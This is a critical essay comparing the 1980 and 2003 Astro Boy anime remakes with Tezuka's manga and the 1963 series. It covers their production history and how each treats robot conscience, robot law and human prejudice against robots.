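# The Astro Boy remakes of 1980 and 2003 and their treatment of robot rights

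## The 1963 series and why it was remade twice

*Astro Boy* (*Tetsuwan Atomu*, or "Mighty Atom", in Japanese) is Osamu Tezuka's science fiction story about a robot boy with human feelings and enormous strength. It began as a manga in 1952. Tezuka's studio animated it for television in black and white in 1963, and colour remakes followed in 1980 and 2003. In all three series, Astro spends much of his time rescuing humans who disagree about whether robots like him deserve any rights. The remakes handle that disagreement quite differently from each other, partly because of who made them and under what conditions.

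### The manga and the origin story

Astro first appeared as a side character in *Ambassador Atom* in 1951, and readers liked him enough that Tezuka's editor suggested giving him his own series. Tezuka objected that Astro was a robot. According to a recollection republished by Tezuka Productions, the company Tezuka founded in 1968, the editor replied that they should create "a robot that cries, laughs and gets angry for justice". The new manga ran in the magazine *Shōnen* from April 1952 to March 1968. So Astro got his feelings mainly because an editor wanted children to warm to a machine, but those feelings also raised the question of what people owe a machine that has them.

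In the manga's origin story, Dr. Tenma, the head of the Ministry of Science, loses his son Tobio in a traffic accident. He uses all the ministry's knowledge and resources to build a robot that looks exactly like the boy, and completes it on 7 April 2003, half a century after Tezuka began the series. Tenma loves the robot as a son for a while, but it starts to irritate him because it does not grow. He sells it to a circus, where it gets the name Astro and has to perform. Tenma's successor, Dr. Ochanomizu, wins legal recognition for robots, which frees Astro along with the rest. Ochanomizu builds him a pair of robot parents, and Astro goes to school like any other child, except when he has to save somebody.

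The 1963 series keeps this order of events. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Astro Boy*, Ochanomizu can take Astro out of the circus only after a Robot Bill of Rights has passed. The 1980 series changes more. Tenma forgets a promised trip to an amusement park, so Tobio drives off alone, crashes, and on his deathbed asks his father to build a robot boy and love it as a son. Tenma later disowns the robot on an ocean cruise. Hamegg, the ringmaster of a robot circus, then tricks Astro into signing himself into slavery, and Ochanomizu smuggles him out with the help of Kathy, a performer who has been kind to him. This change matters in a story about rights because Astro now gains his freedom through a sympathetic scientist's help instead of a change in the law.

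The 2003 series drops the sale to the circus from Astro's origin. Instead, Tenma shuts his robot down, and Ochanomizu later finds and revives it. Earlier viewers learned the origin in the first episode, but this series withholds most of it, and Astro has to uncover it himself. Tezuka Productions begins its outline by describing Ochanomizu as the creator of the world's first robot with a heart (*kokoro*, a Japanese word that covers both mind and feeling), and reveals only at the end that someone else created it.

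English versions renamed most of the cast. Atom became Astro Boy in all of them. Dr. Tenma became Dr. Boynton in the American dubs of the first two series, and Tobio became Astor Boynton in the first and Toby Boynton in the second. Dr. Ochanomizu was Dr. Elefun in both of those dubs and Dr. O'Shay in 2003. Astro's younger sister Uran, another of Ochanomizu's robots, was Astro Girl in the 1960s and Zoran in 2003. Acetylene Lamp, the politician who leads the movement against thinking robots in the 2003 series, became Mr. Drake.

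### A cheap series and a large audience

Tezuka founded the studio Mushi Production in 1961 and decided that it needed steady work to support its staff. He proposed making a half-hour of animation every week, which his staff told him was impossible. According to recollections that Tezuka Productions assembled for Google Arts & Culture, his answer was to cut the number of drawings and find ways to hide the lack of movement.

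Kaczorowski (2010), in *The Reciprocal Actions of the Film Works of Osamu Tezuka and Television*, lists some of the ways the studio reduced the number of drawings it needed: still shots, loops, reused backgrounds, and camera moves across a single picture with sound effects. The studio also kept a bank of finished drawings for reuse. Short animated programmes had already appeared on Japanese television, including *Instant History* in 1961, which had episodes of two to five minutes. *Astro Boy* was new in filling a drama-length slot with fresh animation each week.

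Sources differ on how cheap the series was. Kaczorowski puts the average episode at 550,000 yen, close to the price of an inexpensive live drama, while Anime News Network's *Astro Boy (TV 1/1963)* lists a production cost of 2,100,000 yen. The broadcaster may have paid the lower amount while the studio spent the higher one. That would fit Kaczorowski's point that Mushi could not have kept going without licensing Astro's image for toys, food and textiles.

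Audiences did not seem to mind the shortcuts. The first episode aired on Fuji Television on 1 January 1963 with a rating of 27.4%, and the 84th, in August 1964, reached 40.7%. The series ran for 193 episodes and ended on 31 December 1966 with Astro sacrificing himself to stop the sun from destroying life on Earth.

The first series was blunter about robots than its rounded drawings suggest. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction notes that robots are second-class citizens who face bigotry from institutions and the public; only one robot police officer has the authority to arrest people. In the episode "Cape Town Lullaby", a man stirs up attacks on robots because he believes they murdered his mother, not knowing that she was a robot and that humans killed her. Astro mostly wants people to see him as a real boy, and he gets upset when he finds that he lacks something human, such as a sense of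 fear. One villain argues that Astro cannot count as human because he is incapable of evil, an idea the 1980 series took much further.

### The detour through *Jetter Mars*

Kaczorowski thinks Tezuka took charge of the 1963 series himself partly because he was disappointed with the adaptations other people made in the 1950s. The 1963 series left him dissatisfied too. In a remark from after Walt Disney's death, which Google Arts & Culture reproduces, he said that he was making television animation with limited movement under the motto "cheap and fast", but that he wanted the excitement only well-animated pictures can give.

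Plans for a new series in 1970 and 1971 came to nothing, and a project finally began in 1974. Mushi Pro's trading subsidiary had gone bankrupt in 1973 and caused the animation studio to collapse, according to Animétudes' *The History of Mushi Pro*. Skwigly's *60 Years of Astro Boy’s Animated Adventures* (2023) reports that the rights to the show passed to one of its sponsors, the confectionery company Meiji Seika, so Tezuka could not revive Astro when he wanted to in 1977.

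Tezuka made *Jetter Mars* instead, with Toei Animation, for Fuji Television. It began as a direct sequel. *Astro Boy Illustrated*, a Japanese book on the franchise, prints Tezuka's proposal, in which Ochanomizu cannot forget the Astro who flew into the sun and sets out to build another. He finds Tenma living as a hermit on the planet Mars. Tenma refuses to come home but gives him a secret blueprint for a more human Astro. The new robot, Mars, has a million horsepower to Astro's hundred thousand. An international robot control organisation fears him, so he may use his full strength only with Ochanomizu's permission. He is also selfish and disobedient, which Tezuka presents as a consequence of making him so human, and he learns morals gradually as he gets into trouble.

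The finished programme kept little of the Astro Boy label. Tenma and Ochanomizu became Dr. Yamanoue, who builds Mars's body and wants to use him for war, and Dr. Kawashimo, who builds his mind and objects. Tezuka Productions describes the conflict as one between a "body for fighting" and a "heart for loving". The show ran for 27 episodes, from February to September 1977. Cartoon Research's *The Tezuka Pro TV Specials 1978-1989* calls it a thinly repackaged Astro Boy. The proposal and the casting tend to support that, since Mari Shimizu and Hisashi Katsuta, the voices of Astro and Ochanomizu, played Mars and Kawashimo. *Astro Boy Illustrated* considers it a separate work in the end, about a robot growing up. Tezuka had spent 1977 working on a robot whose trouble comes from being too human, and the idea of a design that humanises a robot returned in 1980 as the Omega Factor, a circuit that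 lets a robot break the rules binding it.

### The 1980 remake

A run of successful specials brought Astro back to television. From 1978, Nippon Television showed feature-length Tezuka animations during its annual charity broadcast, and they were popular enough for the network to take on a full series. It signed directly with Tezuka Productions, bypassing the usual advertising agency. Skwigly dates the end of the rights dispute to 1980 and credits the new arrangement with giving Tezuka colour, a better budget and more freedom than he had at Mushi.

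Explanations of the 1980 remake also mention, reasonably, that the first series was in black and white and that stations seldom reran it. The 1963 series had also aired outside Japan, although some explanations claim it had not. NBC Enterprises, the American network's syndication business, began supplying it to stations in the United States in September 1963 and eventually adapted 104 episodes. Anime News Network lists later runs in South Korea and Mexico, both before 1980. According to Tezuka, when he introduced himself to Walt Disney at the New York World's Fair in 1964, Disney said he had seen *Astro Boy* in Los Angeles. The mistaken claim may have started as a narrower point, that a black-and-white series had become hard to sell abroad. NBC had withdrawn the series by the early 1970s.

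The new series ran for 52 episodes, from 1 October 1980 to 23 December 1981, and moved Astro's creation to 2030. Noboru Ishiguro, who had worked on *Jetter Mars*, directed it. Shimizu and Katsuta returned at Tezuka's request, although a change of network normally meant a change of cast.

Tezuka was closely involved but didn't do everything himself. According to the chronology in Tezuka Productions' *About Tezuka Osamu*, he storyboarded the first episode and co-directed it with Takashi Anou. He then wrote the second, in which Astro meets his rival Atlas, a robot that criminals built from Astro's stolen plans. He also wrote episodes 9 and 27, storyboarded episode 26, and wrote and directed the last one, "Astro Boy's First Love". Three of those six episodes are about Atlas, which suggests that the rivalry particularly interested him. He meant it to show that good and evil both have their weaknesses.

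### The 2003 remake

The second remake was timed to Astro's birthday, which Tezuka had set in the story as 7 April 2003. The new series premiered in Japan the day before, on Sunday 6 April, and also marked forty years since the 1963 series began. Tezuka had died on 9 February 1989, so this was the first of the three animated series made without him.

A much larger group of companies took his place. Tezuka Productions made the series with Sony Pictures Entertainment Japan, the advertising agency Dentsu and Fuji Television. Sony's American side also took part. According to Skwigly, the partners aimed at both Japanese and Western audiences from the start of development. Each of the 50 episodes reportedly cost more than $250,000, and the last aired on 28 March 2004.

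The director, Kazuya Konaka, came from live action and had never worked in animation. The producers chose him because he had directed a live-action video of *Black Jack*, Tezuka's manga about an unlicensed surgeon, in 1996. Konaka and several of his Japanese writers had also worked on the *Ultraman* superhero programmes, and he described them as a generation with a strong attachment to Tezuka's work. The credits also list American writers, including Larry Bischof and the team of Hickey & McCoy, and two story editors, Marc Handler and Joe D'Ambrosia. The Japanese and American sides did not always want the same tone. Katsuta still voiced Ochanomizu, forty years on, but Shimizu gave up the part of Astro on the day the first episode aired, and Makoto Tsumura took over.

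### Separate episodes against one long conflict

The difference in how the two remakes tell a story matters more to their treatment of robot rights than their budgets do. The 1980 series consists mostly of self-contained adventures. Its main continuing story, about Atlas, takes up nine episodes with wide gaps between them. The third was episode 9 and the fifth was episode 26. The surgeon Black Jack then appeared as a guest in episode 27. Tenma drops out early and never returns. This format can give one robot's case a whole half-hour, but what humans decide about that robot rarely has to carry over to the next episode.

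The 2003 series also has standalone adventures, especially early on, but they contribute to a growing conflict between humans and robots. Groups hostile to robots frame them for crimes, and public trust in robots falls. Tenma stays in the story as its chief antagonist, arranging many of the dangers Astro faces in order to test him. In the second half, the Blue Knight, a robot who rescues mistreated robots, loses patience with humans and founds a separate robot nation, and the humans go to war over it. An injustice to a minor robot in one episode can therefore influence a character's decision many episodes later, which the 1980 format hardly allows outside the Atlas stories.

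## How a robot acquires a conscience

In the Atlas stories, the 1980 series presents its main idea about where a robot's conscience comes from. In the 1963 series, a villain refused to count Astro as human because Astro was incapable of evil. The 1980 remake takes up that objection by giving Atlas the ability to do wrong and following what he does with it over nine episodes. In the 2003 series, a robot's heart develops through his experiences, and Dr. Tenma spends most of the story trying to steer that development.

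### The Omega Factor

At the start of the 1980 series, Tenma is trying to build a robot that can express human emotions and has just failed for the fourth time. A criminal named Skunk Kusai visits him and offers him a circuit called the Omega Factor. According to the Astro Boy Wiki, a fan encyclopedia, the circuit bypasses all the inhibitions in a robot's programming and makes the robot "just like a human". A robot with the circuit could also ignore the robot law, which requires robots to obey humans and forbids them to cause harm. Tenma throws Skunk out. Tenma's son Tobio then suggests making a robot child, and Tenma builds Astro without the circuit.

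Skunk secretly copies the plans and takes them to Count Walpurgis in Bavaria, who wants a super robot to help him take over the world. Walpurgis uses the plans to build Atlas, a robot boy with all of Astro's powers, and puts the Omega Factor into him. The two robots stay connected in some way. When Walpurgis switches Atlas on, Astro's mind goes blank, his eyes blink red and he disappears from Tenma's house.

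Skunk offers the circuit as a way to make robots more human, but it can't be what gives a robot feelings, because Astro has them without it. He wants to please his father, Tenma, and rushes to save him when a robot-disposal tank carrying him goes berserk. According to the Astro Boy Wiki's entry on Atlas, the circuit adds the ability to hurt humans.

This was a big change from the manga. The 1980 Atlas has to find his own motive, while in the manga the motive belongs to the man who made him. Astro Boy Wiki's *Atlas*, a summary of the March 1956 story, describes a Black Latin American scientist named Dr. Ram who builds Atlas to take revenge on the white and Asian people who treated his people like slaves. Above all, he wants to avenge his mother, whom her masters beat to death.

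### What Livian teaches Atlas

Astro Boy Online's *Astro Boy vs. Atlas*, a detailed fan synopsis of the second episode, describes how Skunk takes charge of Atlas's education and struggles to teach him. Skunk sends Atlas to rob a transport vehicle, and Atlas destroys it and everything inside. Skunk then explains what money is and sends him to rob a market, but Atlas comes back with the receipts. When Skunk complains that the robot is stupid, Walpurgis replies that the Omega Factor lets Atlas do things other robots can't, such as behave like a human and commit evil deeds. At this point Atlas is free to commit crimes but doesn't understand their purpose.

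Livian, Walpurgis's robot maid, is the only one who treats Atlas kindly. She tells him that he mustn't be evil and should protect those weaker than himself, and he asks whether she could be like a mother to him. Skunk then takes Atlas along to wreck an ocean liner with icebergs and steal its gold. Astro, who is on board, breaks up the icebergs, fights Atlas and runs out of energy. Atlas is about to destroy Astro, but remembers what Livian said. He carries Astro back to the ship, promising to kill him next time.

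Atlas has learned a rule from someone he loves, but he doesn't yet care much about Astro. Then Livian accidentally breaks a statue, and Count Walpurgis dismantles her to punish her. Atlas chases the count's car and sends it over a cliff, but missile fire badly damages him during the chase. He uses the count's laboratory to rebuild himself and Livian as adults. From then on he believes that robots are superior to humans, and he keeps asking Astro to help him take over the world.

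The circuit only partly explains this, because the two robots' upbringings also differ. Astro has good reason to resent humans too, since Tenma disowns him on that same voyage and Hamegg puts him to work as a slave. But Kathy looks after him at the circus and Dr. Ochanomizu gets him out, while no human does anything comparable for Atlas. Atlas wants to attack his maker because he has lost Livian, though he could not do so without the Omega Factor.

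Episode 26 comes closer to showing what the Omega Factor circuit does by itself. The Robot Vikings, a gang of Atlas's former soldiers who rebelled after he gave them the circuit, rampage through the city and throw Astro's dog, Jump, into a tall building. Nothing suggests that anyone taught them what Livian taught Atlas. Astro berates Atlas for using the circuit so blindly, and Atlas brushes this off. But he wants to repay Astro for rescuing Livian from the gang's cavern, so Astro asks for medicine for Jump. The request puzzles Atlas, but he makes the medicine and delivers it to the vet.

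Atlas's story ends in episode 43, "Atlas Forever". Alien invaders destroy several space stations, and the world's nations blame him. Captain Keeley, whose brother died on one of the stations, hunts him with a laser that can damage the Omega Factor. Livian tells Astro that he and Atlas are brothers because they share a design. Astro tries to warn Atlas, but Keeley finds Atlas and shoots him.

The order of events suggests that Atlas turns good because of Livian's persuasion and Keeley's example, rather than because the laser broke his circuit. After the shooting, Astro begs him to help fight the invaders, but Atlas still refuses and hopes that all the humans die. Livian tells him that Astro fights out of love, then shows him the battle. Keeley, a human Atlas had good reason to hate, has admitted he was wrong about him and sacrifices himself to destroy several invaders. Atlas joins the fight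 only after seeing this, and he and Livian give their lives dragging the invaders' base into deep space.

Tezuka Productions says the pairing of Astro and Atlas shows the weaknesses of both good and evil, which fits these episodes fairly well. Atlas's weakness is Livian. Walpurgis, who survives his fall, plants a bomb in her body to force Atlas to use a powerful cannon. Astro's weakness is that he has to ask permission. He is supposed to wait for Ochanomizu's consent before he fights the Robot Vikings, and the police order him to stay at home. The explanation leaves out that Livian also saves Atlas by persuading him to change his mind.

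*Remake of Astro Boy*, a programme note from the Melbourne International Film Festival, draws a harsher moral. It observes that Astro befriends many of his robot enemies and concludes that in Tezuka's work, robots, monsters, spirits and animals are fine and man is the problem. This fits Skunk and Walpurgis, but not "Atlas Forever", where Atlas changes his mind only after seeing a man behave well.

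### A heart that grows

Astro's origin in the 2003 series has no Omega Factor. Ochanomizu uses the energy of all of Metro City to bring him to life, and Astro wakes with the mind of a newborn. He goes on an innocent rampage that annoys everyone around him, then learns, mostly by going to school and making friends. By episode 24 his sense of fairness is sharper than his friends'. When his friend Kenichi scores the goal that wins a championship, the crowd cheers, but Astro is upset because he knows it was a foul.

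Astro Boy Wiki's *Astro Boy (2003)* describes Astro Boy as built with "Kokoro", an advanced form of artificial intelligence. This most likely means that Tenma gave him the capacity for a heart, which then developed through experience.

Astro's most important experience came before Ochanomizu found him. After Tenma built Astro to replace Tobio, the robot's mind developed and he began to rebel. Tenma tested him by taking him to Plant 7, which processes discarded robots. Astro was so angry at what he saw that he destroyed the plant. Tenma, now afraid of robots with minds, shut him down with a device called the Kill Ring. He then destroyed all the other robots with minds that were still in development. As a result, he came into conflict with Ochanomizu and lost his place at the Ministry of Science.

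Astro's anger here is the best evidence in either remake for a conscience that nobody taught. He certainly didn't learn it from Tenma, whom both he and Tobio describe as loving no one. But Astro is a copy of Tobio, who went through something similar with his father before dying, so the anger could be Astro's own or partly Tobio's.

Tenma's fear later turns into ambition. After Ochanomizu revives Astro, Tenma watches him develop and concludes that such robots could surpass humans as a species. He wants Astro to become king of the robots, with himself as their god. According to Tezuka Productions, he challenges Astro by creating robots that are hostile to humans. He does much of this through Shadow, a robot scientist he built as his own double. Tenma thinks a robot's mind develops by winning fights, but Astro spends his fights trying to talk his opponents out of fighting, so he keeps developing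 in a direction Tenma doesn't want.

### The other Atlas and the omegachip

One of Tenma's robots is a new version of Atlas, who fits the idea of a growing heart rather badly. Tokugawa, the wealthy head of a conglomerate, asks Tenma to recreate his dead son Daichi as a robot who can succeed him. The robot has Daichi's memories, including his hatred of his father and other humans. He renames himself Atlas and destroys the conglomerate's headquarters during a meeting to choose the successor.

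This Atlas starts life with a grudge he did nothing to acquire. Astro beats him, and Tenma rebuilds him with more power. In the same episode, Ochanomizu tells Astro that he too began as a replacement for a dead son and that Tenma abandoned him. This hurts Astro deeply, but he still goes to the Moon to stop Atlas. Tokugawa also goes, to destroy the monster he paid for. The building breaks apart around the three of them, and they are about to be swept into space when another memory comes back to Atlas and interrupts the hatred that his earlier memories caused.

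Atlas returns in episode 37, which borrows the name of the 1980 circuit but reverses its function. The reused name may be a deliberate joke for people who remembered the older series. A crooked dealer recovers Atlas's wreckage and passes it to Dr. Pavlos, a former deputy director of the Ministry of Science. Pavlos implants an omegachip, a device for controlling robots, which makes Atlas violent, and plans to put one in every robot in the world. This Atlas is dangerous because he can't refuse orders, unlike the 1980 Atlas, who is dangerous because nobody can give him any. The later episode blames the violence on the human who gives the orders.

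### Pluto in each version

The clearest way to compare the series is through "The Greatest Robot on Earth", a story that every anime adaptation of the original has included, according to Eisenbeis's *From Astro Boy to Pluto* (2023). Comics Review's *Astro Boy volume 3* (2016) dates the manga version to between June 1964 and January 1965. In the story, a sultan commissions a huge robot named Pluto, who must prove himself the greatest by destroying the world's strongest robots, including Astro.

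In the manga, Pluto's programming forces him to keep destroying robots. Woodrow Phoenix, reviewing the story for the comics site Slings & Arrows, calls him a conflicted antihero who takes no pleasure in this work and does decent things to make up for it. Astro eventually persuades him to help stop a volcanic explosion. The review blog Soliloquy in Blue (2009) finds this surprisingly touching, because Pluto becomes great by helping, which he could never have done by fighting.

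Evidence for the 1963 adaptation is thin. In a short synopsis of the episode *The Greatest Robot on Earth (part two)*, Pluto easily defeats the six other robots and starts to question his actions after meeting Astro. In this account, as in the manga, Pluto changes because of Astro's influence.

In episodes 24 and 25 of the 1980 series, Pluto changes through a series of favours. Badly damaged in a fight, he begs Astro to switch on the beacon that will summon his master, and Astro does. Later Pluto has the chance to tear Astro apart but lets him go as thanks. Astro asks him to give up fighting, but Pluto says he can't because it is his primary purpose. His next-to-last opponent, Photar, looks after orphans and asks for time to say goodbye to them. Pluto agrees, but still destroys him afterwards, in a storm that cuts off Photar's solar power.

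The sultan arranges the final battle in a volcanic valley. When an eruption threatens the nearby villages, Astro throws boulders into the vent and pleads for help. Pluto refuses at first, then joins in, to the sultan's annoyance. Astro tells him that he is a good robot after all. The sultan's scientist, Dr. Abraham, then unveils Bora, a robot with twice Pluto's horsepower. Pluto asks Astro to give his regards to Uran and dies trying to destroy Bora.

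In the 2003 series, Pluto begins to change earlier, and the change is mostly internal. Shadow builds him to be the strongest robot in the world, as part of Tenma's plan to test Astro. Astro asks Pluto why robots should fight each other, and Pluto keeps thinking about the question, although he doesn't understand the feeling behind it. Then he meets Uran, and he begins to feel something when he hears her song. She is frightened of him but gradually sees that he is kind. Astro wrongly thinks Pluto has hurt her, and they fight. Uran is injured trying to stop them, and Pluto walks away from Astro, who is holding her and can't defend himself.

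Pluto still has his mission, and Tenma kidnaps Ochanomizu to force Astro into another fight, again at a volcano. Pluto should win, but his feelings are weakening him. Shadow treats Pluto's conscience as a fault and brings in Dark Pluto, a robot without a heart, to replace him. In the 1980 series, the replacement is Bora, who is simply stronger than Pluto.

Uran appears in both remakes, but in 1980 she is mainly a hostage, and an emergency in which Pluto can be useful finally changes his mind. In 2003 he has already begun to change before he reaches the volcano, which makes his change easier to believe. The 1980 version has the better final test, though, because Pluto has to help people who can do nothing for him.

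### Episodes that don't fit

In the 1980 series, a robot has freedom installed and is taught to be good, while in the 2003 series its conscience grows from a capacity that someone built in. Neither series follows its pattern consistently.

Robots without the Omega Factor also seem to misbehave. In episode 7 Skunk talks a newly activated robot into joining his crime spree, and in episode 13 he corrupts one that can turn invisible. Neither plot depends on the circuit. Dr. Abraham, who turns out to be a robot, built Bora without the sultan's knowledge to prove that brute force isn't everything. Even Astro, under police orders to stay at home, disguises himself as a dog and sneaks out to find the Robot Vikings. Pluto's disobedience is easier to reconcile with the robot law, since he is saving people. The circuit seems to matter in the Atlas stories but play little part in many of the others,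 as one would expect from a series of mostly separate adventures.

One problem with the 2003 series is that it sometimes treats a mind as something people can remove and put back. In episode 15, a robot called Sakabot drains the intelligence from other robots and leaves them repeating basic programs. It does the same to two humans, so the story at least treats human and robot minds alike. In episode 31, the young roboticist Reno deliberately gives his deep-sea robot a cowardly temperament so that it will sense danger. In episode 43, by contrast, an undercover robot named Klaus lives as a human for so long that he develops human feelings, and he runs away to hear a song he loves before his owners erase his memory.

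### Tenma and Astro at Plant 7

If Astro's conscience comes from his experiences, erasing his memory should erase it. Tenma tries this near the end of the series. During the war over Robotania, the robot nation in Antarctica, he finds Astro injured in a crevasse, orders him to break with humans and become king of the robots, and offers him a new body. Astro refuses and flies off.

Later a missile explosion leaves Astro unconscious, and Ochanomizu's repairs fail to wake him. Tenma turns up at Ochanomizu's door and says that only he can fix Astro, so Ochanomizu entrusts the robot to him. Tenma revives Astro with altered memories, so that Astro believes he is human and that Tenma is his real father. He doesn't recognise Ochanomizu. His school friends and Uran eventually bring his memories back. We never really learn whether Astro would have stayed good without them, but the plot makes his conscience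 depend on people who know him.

In the last episode, Tenma seizes the Ministry of Science, threatens to blow it up and demands to see Astro alone. They meet at Plant 7. Tenma explains why he abandoned Astro and tries one last time to recruit him, but Astro refuses. Tenma then raises the temperature of the blast furnace, meaning to die there, and tells Astro to leave. Astro had wrecked the plant in anger when Tenma first brought him there. This time he stays, puts his arms around Tenma and forgives him. Tenma breaks down and lets the police arrest him.

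## Prejudice against robots and the fight over their legal standing

The robot law, which Tezuka set out in the manga, determines what Astro may do and what humans may do to him. His conscience doesn't give him any rights. The 1980 series rarely deals with the law and mostly shows Astro or a friendly human rescuing mistreated robots one at a time. In the 2003 series, hostility to robots becomes a political movement, and the conflict ends in a war.

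### The robot law

People often cite Astro as evidence that the Japanese see robots as companions while Westerners see them as servants. They usually compare him with the robots of the American writer Isaac Asimov, whose Three Laws of Robotics forbid a robot to harm humans, require it to obey them, and let it protect itself only when the first two laws allow. In *The Meaning of Robots*, Okumura (2014) doubts the contrast and points to the thirteen articles of robot law in Astro's world. Under the first, robots exist to make humans happy. Article 11 makes robots free and equal, but "only insofar as it serves the purpose". Any robot that leaves its country and acts without permission from the Ministry of Robots faces indefinite loss of energy or disassembly.

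Okumura considers this harsher than Asimov's laws, and the clauses support this view. "The purpose" presumably means the human happiness of the first article, so robots are equal only as long as humans find them useful. Asimov's laws don't grant robots equality, but they also don't punish travel with dismantling. Tezuka's law has no definitive text, and a version in a collection of his studio's papers has only ten articles.

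The Slings and Arrows' *Astro Boy Volume 19*, a review of an English manga volume, goes further and describes the laws as protecting humans while making robots slaves, with no freedom of thought or movement. The clause on leaving the country supports the claim about movement, but the claim about thought seems too strong, because Astro often argues with humans and nobody punishes him for his opinions.

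The Robot Bill of Rights in the opening episode of the 1963 series seems more modest than its name suggests. It evidently limits what an owner can do, since it gets Astro out of the circus, but it doesn't make robots equal to humans. Still, it frees robots Ochanomizu has never met, and neither remake has a comparable scene.

### The Blue Knight in the manga

Tezuka challenged the law most strongly in "The Blue Knight", which ran from October 1965 to March 1966. According to The Slings and Arrows, he wrote in an introduction that people had pressed him in 1965 to make Astro darker and angrier to suit the mood of the times.

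Astro Boy Online's *volume 19* gives the plot in detail. Astro's classmate Shibugaki hits a new robot pupil, Tonto, and dares him to hit back, knowing that the robot law forbids it. Tonto hits him. Astro tells Tonto that he could have killed the boy, and Tonto doesn't care. The incident alarms Ochanomizu enough that he brings up Atlas, the first robot on record to hurt humans deliberately. (Atlas did so with an Omega Factor, so the circuit was already part of the manga before the 1980 series built a plot around it.)

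Meanwhile the Blue Knight, an armoured robot on a flying mechanical horse, is attacking mines where robots work and factories that scrap old robots. He feels no remorse if humans die in these raids. He asks Astro to help him found a kingdom where robots don't have to obey humans, but Astro refuses because innocent people would be killed.

A test changes Astro's mind. Count Burg, a nobleman, finds the Blue Knight's sword and discovers that it shocks some robots but not others. He declares that only robots of the Blue Knight's kind can hold it safely, so they must be as dangerous as the Knight. The police have the sword copied, test every robot with it, and send those who feel nothing to the scrapyard. Ochanomizu calls this insane, but the others overrule him. Astro, his sister Uran and his brother Cobalt are cleared because they get a shock, but their parents feel nothing. Astro takes his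 parents from the police by force and brings the whole family to join the Blue Knight in the mountains, where hundreds of robots have fled.

Astro now supports a separate robot nation, though he still doesn't want to hurt humans needlessly. The robots hold off Burg's army, partly because robot civilians give their energy to the fighters. But when the Blue Knight decides to execute the captured soldiers, Astro fights him. The Blue Knight's maker, Dr. Los, arrives to explain his past, and the Blue Knight throws a spear at him. Astro gets in the way and is destroyed.

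Los then explains that Burg was the first human to take a robot as his bride when he married the Blue Knight's sister Maria. He beat her for objecting when he whipped his robot servants, and when her little brother Tonto tried to rescue her, he smashed them both to pieces. Los couldn't bear to throw the bodies away, so he secretly altered the Blue Knight to turn into each of them at times. The Tonto at Astro's school was the Blue Knight. Just after the Blue Knight apologises for what he did to Astro, Burg grabs the spear and kills him. Ochanomizu, usually the gentlest person in the series, beats Burg up and uses his nose to hammer him into the ground.

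The rebellion doesn't improve the robots' legal position. In the sequel, Dr. Tenma refuses to repair Astro unless he gets him back as his son and the ministry scraps Astro's parents, whom it built without Tenma's permission. The parents tearfully volunteer to be scrapped. Ochanomizu dislikes the bargain but lets Tenma collect Astro, and the family ends up locked in a ministry warehouse.

### One robot at a time

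The 1980 series often shows prejudice against robots but seldom connects one case with another. In episode 4, Astro's new classmates bully him for being a robot just after he escapes the circus. In episode 6, a robot built as a swan princess crash-lands in his yard and describes how the owner of a fairy-tale theme park abuses the robots who work there. A kidnapper takes robot children into slavery in episode 14, and in episode 28 a Hollywood studio keeps its stunt robot in a small box until Uran lets him out.

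The contract that makes Astro the property of Hamegg, the ringmaster, is legally strange, because property can't normally sign a contract and a person can't normally sign away his own freedom. Astro apparently has just enough legal standing to sign himself over to an owner. Nobody overturns the contract, so his escape doesn't protect other robots who sign one like it.

"Frankenstein", the seventh episode, comes closest to a story about robots as a group. After Skunk Kusai talks a powerful new robot into robbing people, the city deactivates almost all its robots, briefly including Astro. According to Astro Boy Wiki, the robberies set off a press frenzy. When the new robot malfunctions in the middle of the city, Astro persuades people to treat the robot as a victim of manipulation. The robot returns to his laboratory, and the police arrest most of the gang, but not Skunk. The episode gives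 this robot a fair outcome but pays much less attention to the larger injustice, that the city switched off thousands of robots for something they hadn't done.

Four weeks later, in episode 11, Astro attends the inauguration of the first robot president, Rag, while an opposition party plots to stop it. It's hard to imagine the same constitution letting one robot become president and another lose consciousness because of a stranger's crimes, as in the earlier episode. A simpler explanation than differing national laws is that the law changes to suit each episode's plot.

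Astro's good record doesn't protect him from suspicion. In episode 19, balloons made to look like him attack the city, and everyone blames him except his family, Ochanomizu and three classmates. Even Ochanomizu can be high-handed with a robot he wants to help. In episode 12 he takes in Goliath, a mining robot from Mars who has crashed to Earth, and has the robot's head removed because it contains a neutron beam. This was a reasonable precaution, but it took away part of Goliath's body. Thieves steal the head, and Goliath pulls the heads off other robots to try them on. He eventually dies when he and Astro struggle over his original head.

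An openly anti-robot organisation does not appear until the fortieth episode, "Blackie Young". Ochanomizu partly rebuilds the remains of an unknown robot, and he and Astro follow the clues to the South Pole and a gang who call themselves the enemies of all robots. In most of the other stories, the people who harm robots want money or power and would probably treat humans just as badly. This suits a series in which kindness is the usual remedy, because Astro can defeat a greedy man or win over a classmate within a half-hour episode.

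### An organised movement

In the 2003 series, some humans persistently oppose robots. Katari first appears in episode 5, on a farm where robots grow giant vegetables. He takes over its weather-control tower and causes disasters to ruin the robots' reputation. In episode 26, he frames Astro. His group hides an unfinished teleportation device on an airship carrying Ochanomizu and many other passengers, planning to send the ship into deep space and blame robots for the loss. The police restrain Astro and drain his energy. The Blue Knight, in his first appearance, defends Astro and helps save the ship.

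Kane, who leads a group called Organics in episode 15, uses a similar method. He wants people to see thinking robots as dangerous, so he sets the intelligence-draining Sakabot on the robots who keep the city running. His own daughter becomes one of its human victims. In episode 11, a local boss named Gustav discovers that circus robots have raised an abandoned human boy, Reno. He spreads the story that they kidnapped him and sets out to dismantle them.

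The faked evidence makes the robots' side rather easy to argue, since viewers always know who was really responsible. The series is more interesting when the fear has some basis. Astro Boy Wiki's *Episode List* describes Acetylene Lamp leading demonstrations outside the Ministry of Science in episode 7, just after the robot Atlas has attacked the city. Lamp is exploiting people's fear, but the attack was real. Ochanomizu would need to explain what happens when a robot with a heart hates humans, and Astro's kindness doesn't fully answer that.

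The series also shows prejudice that arises without a conspiracy. In episode 9, a family's robot chauffeur, Al, ends up in an illegal dump and repairs himself with scrap. He walks into the city calling for Taku, the boy he used to look after, and the police attack him because he looks like a monster. Taku, who has been searching for Al, runs away when he sees him. This is a sadder version of the 1980 "Frankenstein" because Al hasn't committed any crimes.

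Episode 28 is even blunter about prejudice against robots. A businessman named Gazette tries to steal technology from a space power plant run entirely by robots and accidentally sets off explosions. He starts a self-destruct system that will destroy the plant in ten minutes, then flees, blaming the robots. When Ochanomizu asks for a rescue team, the authorities refuse because only robots are on board, so Astro has to go alone. The robots wait at the plant, confident that help is coming. Gazette is the villain, but the authorities are just following their ordinary priorities when they refuse.

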